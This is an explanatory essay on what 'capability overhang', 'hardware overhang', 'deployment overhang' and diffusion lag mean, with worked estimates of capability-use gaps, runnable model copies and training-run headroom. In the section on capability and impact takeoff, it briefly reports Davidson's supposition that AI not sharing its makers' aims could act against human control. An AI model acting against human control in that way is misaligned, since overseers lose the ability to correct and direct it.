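# Capability overhang, deployment overhang and diffusion lag: what the terms mean and how to judge arguments that use them

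## The steps from computer chips to effects on the world

In debates about artificial intelligence, an overhang is a gap between what is already possible and what people are doing. Writers who use the word usually suggest that the gap could close quickly. They apply it to computer chips that could train or run more AI than they do, abilities that a model has but nobody has drawn out, and abilities that people could use but don't. Diffusion lag is the time between an ability becoming available and reaching some stated level of use.

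"There is a huge overhang, so expect a jump" could mean several things. If the speaker means spare computing power, the jump comes when somebody finds a way to use it, either to build a much larger model or to suddenly run many more copies of an existing one. If the speaker means ability that nobody has drawn out, an old model's test scores jump because someone wrote better software around it. If the speaker means a model that its developer is holding back, the jump comes on the release date, and only for outsiders. If the speaker means that firms barely use tools they could already buy, test scores can stay flat for years while usage, revenue and maybe productivity rise.

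One of these predictions could easily fail while the others came true. If every developer stopped training new models tomorrow, the much larger model would not arrive, but better software, a release or a wave of adoption could each still cause a jump.

### From chips to effects, with bookkeeping as the example

Developers use some of the available chips to train a model, and people draw out some of the model's abilities. The developer releases the model, somebody builds products on it, people and firms adopt the products, and effects on the world follow. Each kind of overhang is a gap between two of these levels.

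| Levels compared | Name of the gap |
|---|---|
| Computing power that exists, and the AI it now trains or runs | Hardware overhang |
| A model's best performance for a stated effort, and its ordinary performance | Elicitation gap |
| Models a developer has, and models it lets others use | Release gap |
| What a released model can do, and what products let people do with it | Product gap |
| What available tools can do, and what people do with them | Use gap |

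("Deployment overhang" floats loosely over the bottom three rows.)

The first step is the chips, which a company can own without being able to use. According to the consultancy McKinsey, Microsoft had AI chips in October 2025 that it could not deploy because it lacked data-centre space with power. Chips that have power are used either to train a model or to run one. In training, the chips process an enormous body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Running the model means applying those numbers to a request, such as matching last month's bank statement to the ledger. Training takes vastly more computation than running one copy, so a developer that has just finished training has enough chips to run a great many copies. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten quotes an example from Tom Davidson, who modelled the speed of AI progress for the funder Open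 Philanthropy. In the example, a tenth of the computing power that trained a human-level AI is enough to run 100 million copies of it.

Once a model has been trained, people have to test whether it can do a job such as keeping books, because nobody can tell from its internal numbers. Getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, more computing time or light further training, is called elicitation. Much of the work goes into the scaffold (or harness), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to divide up a job. METR is a research organisation that tests how much AI models can do on their own. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff pick a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks before running the model on the larger set used for the results.

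*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is a fairly careful test of bookkeeping. Experts wrote its 160 tasks, which are set in ten invented companies at month-end and cover reconciling accounts, entering data, explaining variances and working out accruals (costs that belong to this month though the bill comes later). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the grading criteria when it could spend $1 per task and 55.2% when it could spend $50, so a tester with only the smaller budget would have concluded that it was poor at this work. But Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached 47.2% at $1 per task and gained less than five points from the larger budget. Much of what looks like hidden ability in Fable 5 therefore reflects its price, since a dollar buys very little of that model's work. A more elaborate scaffold, which could hand parts of a job to parallel copies of the model, added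 only 1.2 points on average, and the top two models both scored slightly lower with it.

How big the overhang in bookkeeping looks depends largely on which test result one picks. Benchek and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across the main accounting certification exams. On their own tasks, three years later, the best model met 56.4% of the criteria, and no model got more than 2.6% of tasks entirely right in all eight attempts. In one example, Muse Spark reconciled the ledgers and caught a $2,950 labelling error, but missed the main error the task was testing for, which was $23,500 of legal fees that the company had booked in the wrong place. Mercor (2026), the company behind the benchmark, warns in its summary that a model which answers correctly under test conditions may still lose track of the accounting judgment when it has a whole job to work through.

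The gap between AI's bookkeeping ability and the number of firms that let it close their books is enormous if ability is measured by exam scores, but there is hardly any gap if it is measured by the eight-out-of-eight figure. On this evidence, no AI in July 2026 could keep books reliably without supervision, so firms were not ignoring one that could. The evidence leans towards pessimism, because the benchmark's selection process kept tasks on which three leading models had done badly and excluded any task where the model could ask a person a question. Newer models have appeared since. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, lists several at between 81% and 91% accuracy, but it used its own tasks, so the two sets of figures can't be combined to show improvement over time.

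The remaining steps depend less on what the model can do. Its developer decides who may use it, and might for a time keep a model in-house that closes the books properly while customers use a weaker one. Someone then has to build a product around the model, because a model in a chat window can explain an accrual but has no means of posting one. The harness that Benchek and colleagues built with Ramp, a company with its own accounting agent, shows some of what such a product needs. It has a list of permitted tools, a block on repeating an identical action, and a rule that the model may read many files at once but must make its entries one at a time so that they don't collide.

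After that a firm has to buy the product, decide who signs off its entries, and perhaps rearrange the month-end close around it. A firm can buy the product without rearranging anything. In McKinsey's mid-2026 survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI somewhere, but outside a small group of high performers only about a quarter had redesigned workflows around it. The effects come last, sometimes long after adoption, such as hours saved at month-end, cheaper bookkeeping, or a change in how many bookkeepers firms hire. McKinsey compares this to electrification, where the big productivity gains arrived only after factory owners had rearranged their plants around the electric motor.

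### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff, a rapid rise in what AI can do, from impact takeoff, a rapid rise in AI's effects on the world or some part of it. Deployment decisions and bottlenecks of all kinds affect impact much more than capability.

His yardstick for capability takeoff is the time from "20%-AI" to "100%-AI", and it is easy to misread. 20%-AI is AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, counting each task by its economic value. Whether anyone has automated them does not come into it. A world could have 20%-AI and almost no automation. Alexander glosses "can automate" as being smart enough in theory, with the actual automation still waiting on companies to adapt the model and supply whatever machinery it needs. That is a shade looser than "readily", which leaves room for a little adaptation but hardly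 for a decade of reorganisation. The same care helps with McKinsey's estimate that existing technology is in principle enough to automate over half the hours people now work in the United States, Europe and Latin America. That is a statement about ability. (It also covers all work hours and all technologies, so it does not show that 50%-AI has arrived in Davidson's sense.)

In 2023 Davidson guessed that capability takeoff would take about three years. He also guessed that actual deployment of AI that does what its makers intend would take about ten years to rise from 20% of tasks to more than 95%. New technologies usually take decades to show up in economic growth, workers whose jobs are at stake will resist, and people will hesitate to hand over decisions even to a system with a good record. If both guesses are right, the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for will become very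 wide for several years in the middle of the transition.

He was not confident about the ordering and gave counterarguments. A developer might use its best systems for its own research and deploy them only once they were superhuman, which would compress years of impact into a short period. Superhuman systems might also be good at overcoming the obstacles, for instance by persuading regulators with honest arguments. He expected impact to follow capability closely within AI research, because regulation would probably be less of an obstacle there and developers would have more reason to use their systems. He reversed the order for AI that does not share its makers' aims. He thought human caution would limit the impact of such systems until they acted against human control, when their impact would jump without a matching jump in capability.

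### A gap is an amount, a lag is a time

Simple arithmetic connects the gap described by "AI is far ahead of its use" to the lag described by "Firms are about two years behind."

Suppose ability doubles every d months and use today matches the level of ability L months ago. Ability has doubled L/d times since then, so it is now 2^(L/d) times the level in use.

Measurements of d exist, at least for software work. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025, which it rounds to seven months, and every 131 days, a little over four months, counting only from 2023. L is set here at 21 months only to make the division easy.

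With d = 7 the ratio is 2^3, or 8. Models could handle tasks eight times as long as the ones people give them. With d = 4 and the same 21 months it is 2^5.25, about 38. Adoption is no slower in the second case. An observer who watched the gap grow from 8 to 38 might well conclude that firms had become more sluggish, and would be wrong, since all that changed was the speed of the thing they were following. (The gap does not reach 38 overnight, either. If progress speeds up today, the ratio passes about 20 after a year and gets to 38 only after the full 21 months.)

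If ability stops growing, the gap closes in L months, whatever its size. With a lag of 21 months, a gap of 8 and a gap of 38 both close after 21 months. During those months, use keeps retracing the path that ability took, so it grows no faster than before. This weakens the argument that a gap means we should expect a jump in use. For use to jump, the lag has to shrink. With d = 7 again, if the lag falls from 21 months to 7 over the next seven months, use rises eightfold in that time instead of doubling.

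Because L/d is an exponent, small errors in it become large ones in the ratio. Using METR's day counts instead of rounded months changes the 8 to nearly 10 and the 38 to about 29. METR also gives a doubling time of 89 days counting only from 2024, which raises the ratio to around 145. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. That is reassuring about the trend, but a 10% change either way in a four-month doubling time still puts the ratio anywhere from 27 to 57. METR also warns that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks, and its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the abilities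 that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

A large ratio between benchmark results and real work may reflect missing ability rather than a lag. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from work inside their own companies, at 80% success. The extrapolated lengths were 33 and 41 times longer. These ratios are close to the 38 above, but Naam attributes them to real work being messier than the tests, which leaves models able to do much less of it. If so, most of the apparent gap is ability the models never had, and waiting 21 months for adoption to catch up would not close it.

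The formula also simplifies by treating current use as an exact copy of past ability. A firm that signs up for an AI bookkeeper today gets this month's model, not the one from 21 months ago, so any remaining delay comes from the firm's permissions, habits and staffing. Some abilities are never used, while others spread within weeks. "Use" could mean the length of the tasks people hand over or the number of people handing them over, but only task length is in the same units as METR's horizon. The calculation is useful for predicting whether a gap should grow or shrink when progress speeds up or stops, but much less useful for estimating the size of any actual gap.

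## Working out which gap a writer means

None of that arithmetic can start until the reader knows which gap the writer has in mind, and the word "overhang" on its own doesn't settle it. Four questions usually do:

1. Which two levels is the writer comparing? "AI is way ahead" names only one of them.
2. Whose levels are they? The chips could belong to one company or to the whole world, and the users could be a handful of programmers or everyone with an office job.
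3. What would close the gap? It might take a new algorithm, a better prompt, a release, a product, or a few years of retraining staff.
4. How fast does the writer think it would close?

Writers often don't say how fast the gap could close. Readers then tend to assume it could close suddenly, because "overhang" suggests something that could fall at any moment. If a text is vague about which levels the gap lies between, the writer's recommendations can help identify them. A writer who wants better tests probably has a different gap in mind from one who wants training courses for civil servants.

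These questions show that two quotations that sound almost identical refer to different gaps. Clark (2022) wrote in *Import AI 310*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, that "today's models are far more capable than we think". In June 2026 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told an audience in San Francisco that today's models are "more capable than the things we're using them for", according to Microsoft's *Five ways we're confusing AI capability and AI reality*. Both men used the term "capability overhang".

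Clark compared what language models can do with what researchers know they can do. Researchers can close that gap by testing the models more and getting better at testing, though in that issue he didn't say how fast it would close. Scott compared what models can do with what people and organisations do with them. He thought closing that gap would take integration work, governance, changes in how organisations run and a lot of fiddling with old computer systems, and he warned his audience not to expect deployment everywhere at a "crazy fast" pace.

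Suppose testers discovered a hundred new abilities in an existing model. Clark's gap would shrink, while Scott's would stay the same size but look bigger, because people would know of a hundred more things that nobody was using the model for.

### Hardware overhang and compute overhang

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "hardware overhang" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, while discussing how fast AI might improve once it reached human level. *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, defines the term as a situation in which enough chips to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time somebody develops the software. The owners of those chips can divert them from other work, so there are probably a great many powerful systems soon after the first. If the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive,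 powerful AI stays rare for a while.

That definition does well on the four questions. It compares the chips that could run such systems, including any that owners could repurpose, with the chips that are running them. The gap closes about as fast as owners can repurpose their chips.

The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, uses "computing overhang" differently, to mean a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. Its example comes from a 2010 report by a council of advisers to the US president. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving a standard production-planning problem. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. Taken at face value, those figures mean that a 1988 computer running the 2003 algorithms could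 have solved the problem tens of thousands of times faster.

In 1988 the computers could do far more than they were doing, but nobody had the algorithms to use the extra capacity. The gap took fifteen years to close, which makes it a slightly odd illustration for an entry that goes on to warn of an intelligence explosion, in which AI would improve itself very rapidly. The example shows that algorithms can waste a lot of computing power, but it gives no reason to think that people will find the better ones all at once.

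Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo “compute overhang”*, reported that researchers had not agreed on a definition of "compute overhang" or "hardware overhang" and were using several. (To "taboo" a word, in LessWrong slang, is to stop using it and say what you mean instead.) When he asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant, they disagreed. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, which he did not consider a useful concept.

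When a reader asked why not, Stein-Perlman answered that with arbitrarily good methods people could train human-level AI on very little hardware. A claim about hardware is therefore only relevant once the speaker has said how good the algorithms are. He added that for forecasts and decisions what matters is how much hardware a lab is using and how much it could use if it wanted, rather than the world's total supply. (This is the question of whose levels they are, and it's easy to forget with chips, because global totals are the numbers that get into the news.)

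He proposed that, if the field had to have one standard definition, "compute overhang" should mean the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. He still thought it better to avoid the term or define it at every use.

He had asked only a few friends, but the replies to his post supported his point. One reader wanted to keep using the term to mean that the world might be one or a few easy insights away from building AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) with much less computing power than the largest training runs so far. That reader admitted that the idea is fuzzy, because even someone who knew every possible design would be unsure how long researchers would take to find the right one. Another reader listed their own uses of the term, including the chance that a couple of hackers in a garage make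 a breakthrough, the difference between the computing power needed to build an AI and to run it, and how likely controls on computing power are to change the course of research. Several of these are possible consequences of a gap rather than gaps themselves.

In a further reply, a reader objected that the proposed standard had drifted away from Bostrom's subject, the speed of events after AGI arrives, and suggested two terms. A "pre-AGI" overhang exists to the degree that somebody could invent an algorithm good enough for AGI before training runs reach the largest size people could manage. The reader first described a "post-AGI" overhang as the gap between the computing power used to build the first AGI and the amount more efficient designs would need. After someone asked what that meant, the reader redefined it as the gap in intelligence between the first AGI and a better design using the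 same amount of computing power.

Those two versions make different claims. If a better design needs a tenth of the chips, we can't infer from that how much more intelligence the full set of chips would now produce, which is a much harder question. The reader was trying to be careful and still changed one of the levels within a few comments.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), also by Stein-Perlman, gives a usable definition. There is an overhang to the extent that leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable, especially by using more computing power for training, if they wanted to and nobody stopped them. He measures it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If the largest run so far took 10^26 arithmetic operations and a lab could quickly do one of 10^28, the overhang is two orders of magnitude. He was writing about policies that cap the size of training runs, so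 the gap closes when a government lifts the cap or a lab finds a way around it. He says the result would then fall somewhere between progress resuming at the old pace and the lab leaping to where it would have been without the cap, but he doesn't know where.

Even this didn't satisfy everyone. A reader commented that much of what people mean by "overhang" is about running models: GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips to train but can run on about 8. Replying on the blog of AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman agreed that people had used the word that way but thought the usage had become less common. The difference matters a great deal for the numbers. On the reader's rough figures, the chips that trained GPT-4 could run 1,250 copies of it, a gap of about three orders of magnitude. If the lab was already doing the largest training run it could manage, then by the definition in *Cruxes for overhang*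 its overhang was zero. One lab with one set of chips can have either, depending on which sense the writer picked. (How either gap is supposed to produce a jump in AI is a separate matter.)

### Capability overhang

Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was already using the term "capability overhang" two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He was writing about AI researcher Jason Wei's list of 137 "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and larger ones show after a fairly abrupt improvement. They ranged from arithmetic and unscrambling words to Swahili proverbs. He pointed out that people knew about these abilities only because somebody had built a test for each one, and he asked about the abilities nobody had thought to test for.

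Somebody tested for each of the 137 emergent abilities on the list. They make it plausible that other abilities were still undiscovered, but they don't show how many or how important those were. Emergence is also a difference between a small model and a larger one, whereas a capability overhang is the gap between what a single model can do and what people have found it can do.

In March 2023 he applied the term to GPT-4, which was then new. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the companies deploying the model knew the extent of what it could do, including the harm it could do if misused, and that people would find out together over the coming years. In 2022 he had not said how quickly this would happen, and here he expected it to be slow. His overhang is close to an elicitation gap, but it also includes tasks that nobody has thought to measure.

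By the end of 2025, executives were using similar words in a different sense. Satya Nadella wrote of a "model overhang", in which "capability is outpacing our current ability to use it" (quoted in Chopra, 2025, *Microsoft CEO Nadella warns of AI 'model overhang' in 2026*). According to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability*, this could mean new prompting techniques, further training, or finding the right uses. Better prompts and further training close an elicitation gap, while finding the right uses closes a use gap. A manager could not tell from Nadella's warning whether to hire someone skilled at prompting or rethink the department's work.

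Then, in January 2026, OpenAI defined "capability overhang" three ways in four days.

On 18 January, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) described the capability overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value most people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI's report *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), released on 21 January, described it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI's programme for governments. In the blog post announcing the report, *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) placed the overhang "between those who are taking advantage of these tools and everybody else".

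A firm can use AI heavily and get little value from it, though use and value are easy to confuse. A company might hand its whole month-end close to an AI, then have the same accountants check every entry by hand. It would be using the tool about as fully as anyone could, but saving nothing. Value is also hard to compare with ability because the two have no common unit. Measuring the gap would require a fairly speculative forecast of how much value full use would bring.

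Osborne's version compares the heaviest users with everyone else, without measuring what the tools can do. If the heaviest users cut back to the level of everyone else, his overhang would disappear, but the tools would be more underused than before. If everyone doubled their use, the ratio between heavy and typical use would stay the same, even though typical use had moved closer to what the tools can do.

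All three texts rely on the statistic that the typical power user draws on about seven times as much of the model's "thinking" as the typical user. This compares users with each other, so it fits Osborne's definition but can only be a proxy for what the other two definitions describe. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the measure is an "imperfect proxy" that does not capture the ceiling of what the tools can do.

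The definitions may shift because OpenAI sells these tools, and every version of the gap has the same remedy, which is for more people to use them and to use them more deeply. The gap can still be real, but a reader should ask whether a typical user has any reason to do more, since someone who wants help with a recipe doesn't need seven times as much reasoning from a model.

AI Impacts used "overhang" for a situation in which a great many powerful systems could appear almost at once. By 2026, technology companies were using it for a situation that could last for years. OpenAI says the overhang will not disappear on its own and may even widen, and Scott also doubts that deployment will be fast. Readers who assume that the newer use still implies suddenness will attribute to OpenAI and Scott a prediction they didn't make.

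### Product overhang and deployment overhang

"Product overhang" is a clearer term, mainly because the person best known for using it, Boris Cherny, has explained it himself. Cherny created Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. In a Platformer interview, *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* (2026), he describes product overhang as the idea that a model can already do something, but nobody has built the product that lets it.

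His example comes from after he joined Anthropic in September 2024. Coding products at the time mostly finished the line a programmer was typing. Cherny gave the model access to a terminal, a window for typing commands to a computer, and asked it what music he was listening to. The model wrote a program, in a language he didn't know, to query his music player, which it couldn't have done through an autocomplete product. He built the prototype in a couple of days. Anthropic released a version internally a couple of months later, and a fifth of its engineers started using it on the first day.

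This is a straightforward product gap, and one engineer closed it quickly. But Cherny also says in the interview that the best the model of the time could do was "fancy autocomplete". Taken literally, that would mean there was no overhang. Presumably he meant the best it could do reliably, or in the products people then had, but a reader would need to know which to work out how large the gap was.

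The term's meaning has already started to broaden. Envisioning's *Product Overhang* (2026), an online glossary entry that credits Cherny, also counts overlong instructions that hinder a model and tasks that the model could do but nobody asks it to. Cutting those instructions is elicitation, and the unrequested tasks are a use gap because the remedy is to ask. Only the entry's remaining example, an interface that limits the model to chatting when it could be editing files, is clearly about what the product allows.

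The line between elicitation and product is blurry because the same scaffold can count as either. It's elicitation when testers build it to find out what a model can do, and part of a product once a company ships it to customers.

"Deployment overhang" has no settled definition, and signed definitions are hard to find. An unsigned glossary entry, You On AI Encyclopedia's *Deployment Overhang*, describes it as the gap between what the most advanced AI can do and what users, organisations and institutions have learned to do with it. The next sentence adds products, which merges the product gap with the use gap. The entry also calls the gap "a lag period", which is a length of time. The anonymous writer traces the term to policy discussions around 2022 and 2023 without citing any, so the entry is poor evidence for the term's history and no authority on its meaning.

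The ordinary meaning of "deployment" doesn't show which gap a writer means either. AI developers often use the word to mean releasing a model, so a reader could fairly take "deployment overhang" to be about models that developers are holding back. But a hospital that deploys a model is starting to use one that its developer released long ago.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses the same subject more carefully. It uses the term "deployment gaps" and makes clear that it is comparing what AI can do in controlled settings with its adoption in different sectors. It doesn't make a sudden jump part of the definition, and it reports that experts disagree about whether the gaps will narrow quickly or persist.

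When a text uses "deployment overhang", readers can usually tell which gap the writer means by asking what would close it. If the developer has to make a decision, the writer means a release gap. If engineers have to build something, it's a product gap, and if customers have to change how they work, it's a use gap. Some writers mean all three together, in which case there is no single answer to how fast the gap would close.

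The table gathers the senses, with the more precise name in brackets where there is one.

| Sense | Two levels compared | A user of the term | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang, for running AI | Chips that could run powerful AI once the software exists, and chips running it | AI Impacts | Owners divert chips to AI |
| Compute overhang, for training AI | The largest training run a lab could quickly do, and the largest so far | Stein-Perlman | Labs scale up, perhaps after a government lifts a cap |
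| Computing overhang, from algorithms | What existing chips could do with better algorithms, and what they do now | LessWrong | Someone finds the better algorithms |
| Capability overhang, as undiscovered ability (close to an elicitation gap) | What a model can do, and what people know it can do | Clark | More and better testing |
| Model overhang (elicitation gap and use gap together) | What models can do, and people's ability to use them | Nadella, quoted by Chopra | Better prompts, further training, finding uses |
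| Capability overhang, as under-use (use gap) | What AI tools can do, and what typical users do with them | OpenAI, in its report | People use the tools for more, and harder, work |
| Capability overhang, as missing value | What AI can do, and the value people get from it | OpenAI, on 18 January 2026 | Use that pays off |
| Capability overhang, between people | Those who benefit from AI, and everybody else | Osborne | The others catch up, or the leaders cut back |
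| Product overhang (product gap) | What a model can do, and what products let it do | Cherny, in Platformer | Someone builds the product |
| Deployment overhang (release, product or use gap) | Unsettled | You On AI Encyclopedia, unsigned | Depends on which gap the writer means |

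## Estimating unused hardware

The first three rows of that table are about chips, and each needs its own estimate: how many copies of a new model existing chips could run, how much larger a lab could immediately make the largest training run, and how much more ability better algorithms could get from the same chips. Estimating the number of copies is mostly arithmetic. Estimating the size of the training run also takes some guesses about who could use whose chips, and estimating the gain from better algorithms is mostly guesswork.

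### Early and soft, or late and sharp

In October 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave a conference talk on how fast AI would improve once it reached human level. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised it on his blog. They supposed that human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, and asked whether the explosion would start gradually or sharply. The argument goes like this:

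1. The more fast hardware an AI has, the more it can do, because it can think faster, think better or run in more copies.
2. Suppose hardware is the bottleneck. Researchers then build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough machine, which will be one of the largest in the world. Little computing power is left over for more copies, so at first the explosion goes only as fast as people can add hardware.
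3. Suppose instead that software is the bottleneck. Computers become powerful enough for human-level AI and then keep getting cheaper for years, while researchers hunt for the missing ideas. When they find them, the AI can run in many copies, or very fast, straight away.
4. If hardware is the bottleneck, then, human-level AI comes early and the start is gradual. If software is the bottleneck, it comes late and the start is sharp.

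Early is soft and late is sharp. They thought it would be hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth explosion.

Their evidence mostly suggested that software was the bottleneck. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. They suspected that progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to do one after another, so that 10,000 researchers working for a year probably couldn't beat 1,000 working for ten. In that case the world might see decades of disappointment and then a breakthrough, when cheap chips would be abundant and hardly anyone would be prepared. Sandberg raised the idea of deliberately slowing Moore's law, the steady growth in how much computing a chip can do, but questioned who would want to do so.

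Step 2 assumes that building the first human-level AI takes about as much hardware as running it. That doesn't fit the AI that companies went on to build by spending heavily on computing, because training takes vastly more hardware than running the result and leaves the chips free once it ends. The first human-level AI can therefore arrive in a great many copies even if hardware is the bottleneck. The part of step 2 that still holds is that a lab already at its hardware limit can't do a much larger training run until somebody supplies more chips.

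The evidence that hardware matters less than software has also weakened. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used for AI, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, and the models have become far more capable. That puts the present closer to the case where hardware is the main limit, in which the start should be soft. But the soft start described in 2010 kept pace with Moore's law, doubling about every two years. Growth has been much faster, and so less soft, because developers have spent more every year.

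The two bottlenecks are also hard to separate. The AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen discuss how far AI could get without a huge expansion in chip production, and Greenblatt estimates that researchers at AI companies would work about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the computing power, because they need it for experiments. He bases this on guesses and a few poll questions. If the estimate is roughly right, better software depends partly on more hardware, and a long period in which chips accumulate while software doesn't improve looks less likely than it did in 2010.

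A hardware overhang could still happen if human-level AI needs an idea that nobody has had and that more experiments wouldn't help anyone find. Chips would then accumulate until somebody had the idea, and the transition would be late and abrupt, much as Shulman and Sandberg described.

### How many copies the training chips could run

Suppose a developer trains a model with N parameters (its internal numbers) on D tokens (words or pieces of words) in T seconds. By a common rule of thumb, training requires about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Running the model requires about 2, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training requires those 2 plus about 4 more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

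- The whole training run takes 6ND operations.
- The cluster of chips did them in T seconds, so it can do 6ND/T operations a second.
- Writing one token takes 2N operations, so the cluster can write (6ND/T) ÷ 2N = 3D/T tokens a second.

The model's size cancels out of the estimate. A larger model takes more compute to run, but training it on the same data in the same time also requires a cluster larger by the same factor.

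If training uses 15 trillion tokens and takes 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster can generate about 5.8 million tokens a second. That is enough to run about 116,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

The number of copies depends on the assumed speed of 50 tokens a second. At 5 tokens a second, which is several times faster than most people type, the same chips would run more than a million copies. The total output depends less on this assumption. In 30 days, the cluster could generate as many tokens as it processed in its 90 days of training.

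The estimate counts only arithmetic, but when a model writes, the chips also spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory, and a copy in the middle of a long job has to keep track of everything it has read so far. Real output can therefore be well below 5.8 million tokens a second, and the shortfall varies from chip to chip. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates for Epoch AI that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so counting operations alone would have greatly understated the growth. Agents also often read much more than they write, and reading takes operations too.

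The formula also doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which developers now use after the long first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces large amounts of text and gets a score for it. An estimate for a real model should therefore use only the tokens and days from the first stage.

The formula also assumes that the developer stops training and gives the whole cluster to the new model. In practice, the developer will want chips to train the next model, run experiments and serve customers. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If so, most of the 116,000 copies would have to displace work that somebody is already paying for. A developer could still do this, but much of the hardware would not be "unused".

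And 116,000 copies are not 116,000 extra employees. They never sleep, and they write far faster than people do, but if the model can't do a job then a thousand copies of it can't either, at least without some way of spotting the rare good answer. Copies also get in each other's way. For research work, Greenblatt uses a rule under which doubling the number of people working in parallel speeds the work up by only 1.6 times. By that rule ten times as many workers get it done about five times as fast. (Sandberg's comparison of 10,000 researchers with 1,000 makes the same point without the exponent.)

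The result is far from both earlier figures for the number of copies. The rough numbers for GPT-4 gave 1,250, and much of the difference arises because that figure counted each set of eight chips as one copy, although such a set can write for many users at once. In Davidson's example, a tenth of the training compute ran 100 million copies. For the formula to give that number at 50 tokens a second per copy, the cluster would have to process training data about 8,600 times faster than the one above. Davidson was presumably assuming that human-level AI takes an enormous amount of training, and the more training a model needs, the more copies its maker can run afterwards.

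The reader who supplied the GPT-4 numbers in a comment to AI Impacts added that the mismatch grows with model size. If a developer triples a model's parameters, training takes nine times as much compute, but running the model takes only three times as much. This follows from the formula if the training data also triples.

### How much larger the largest training run could be

The relevant amount for a training run is the number of chips one developer can bring together, but most published figures measure something else. These figures are of two kinds, which are easy to confuse because both have names like "global AI computing capacity".

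One measure is the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth can also jump in a single quarter. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power shipped by Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled from its second fiscal quarter of 2026 to its third.

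The other is the total stock, meaning everything companies have installed so far. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the stock had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025 and that companies installed 2.7 times as much that year as in 2024.

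The stock can grow faster than sales do. When sales have recently shot up, most of the stock is new and it is small compared with what is arriving, so the next year's deliveries greatly increase it. If the stock is 400 chips and companies buy 100 a quarter, it doubles in a year even if sales don't grow. A policy that froze chip sales at today's level would therefore leave the stock growing for a long time.

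Even careful readers could confuse growth in chip sales with growth in total capacity. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and describes it as growth in total available capacity, but the trend was fitted to the chips sold each quarter. The figure is therefore comparable to You's 2.5-fold, which starts later and excludes the surge of 2023.

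The total stock of chips matters for running copies of a model, because copies can run anywhere. A training run needs chips that work closely together, usually in one place. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The largest site on its summary page is a data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a little under 5% of the 15 million.

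A developer with the whole New Carlisle site to itself could have done a training run roughly four times larger than any known one. An H100 does at most about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the site could do about 2 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26. All the world's chips together could do a run about 90 times larger than Grok 4's, if anyone could connect them.

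The figure of 4 is uncertain, because both the site and the run have probably been surpassed and developers don't usually publish the size of their runs, but it's still a better guide than the 90. In late 2025 five big technology companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power. Much of it is not used by the leading AI developers, but the companies that hold it have customers and plans of their own for it. Some of those chips are for rent, but a developer would have to outbid the current renters and would get chips spread over dozens of sites.

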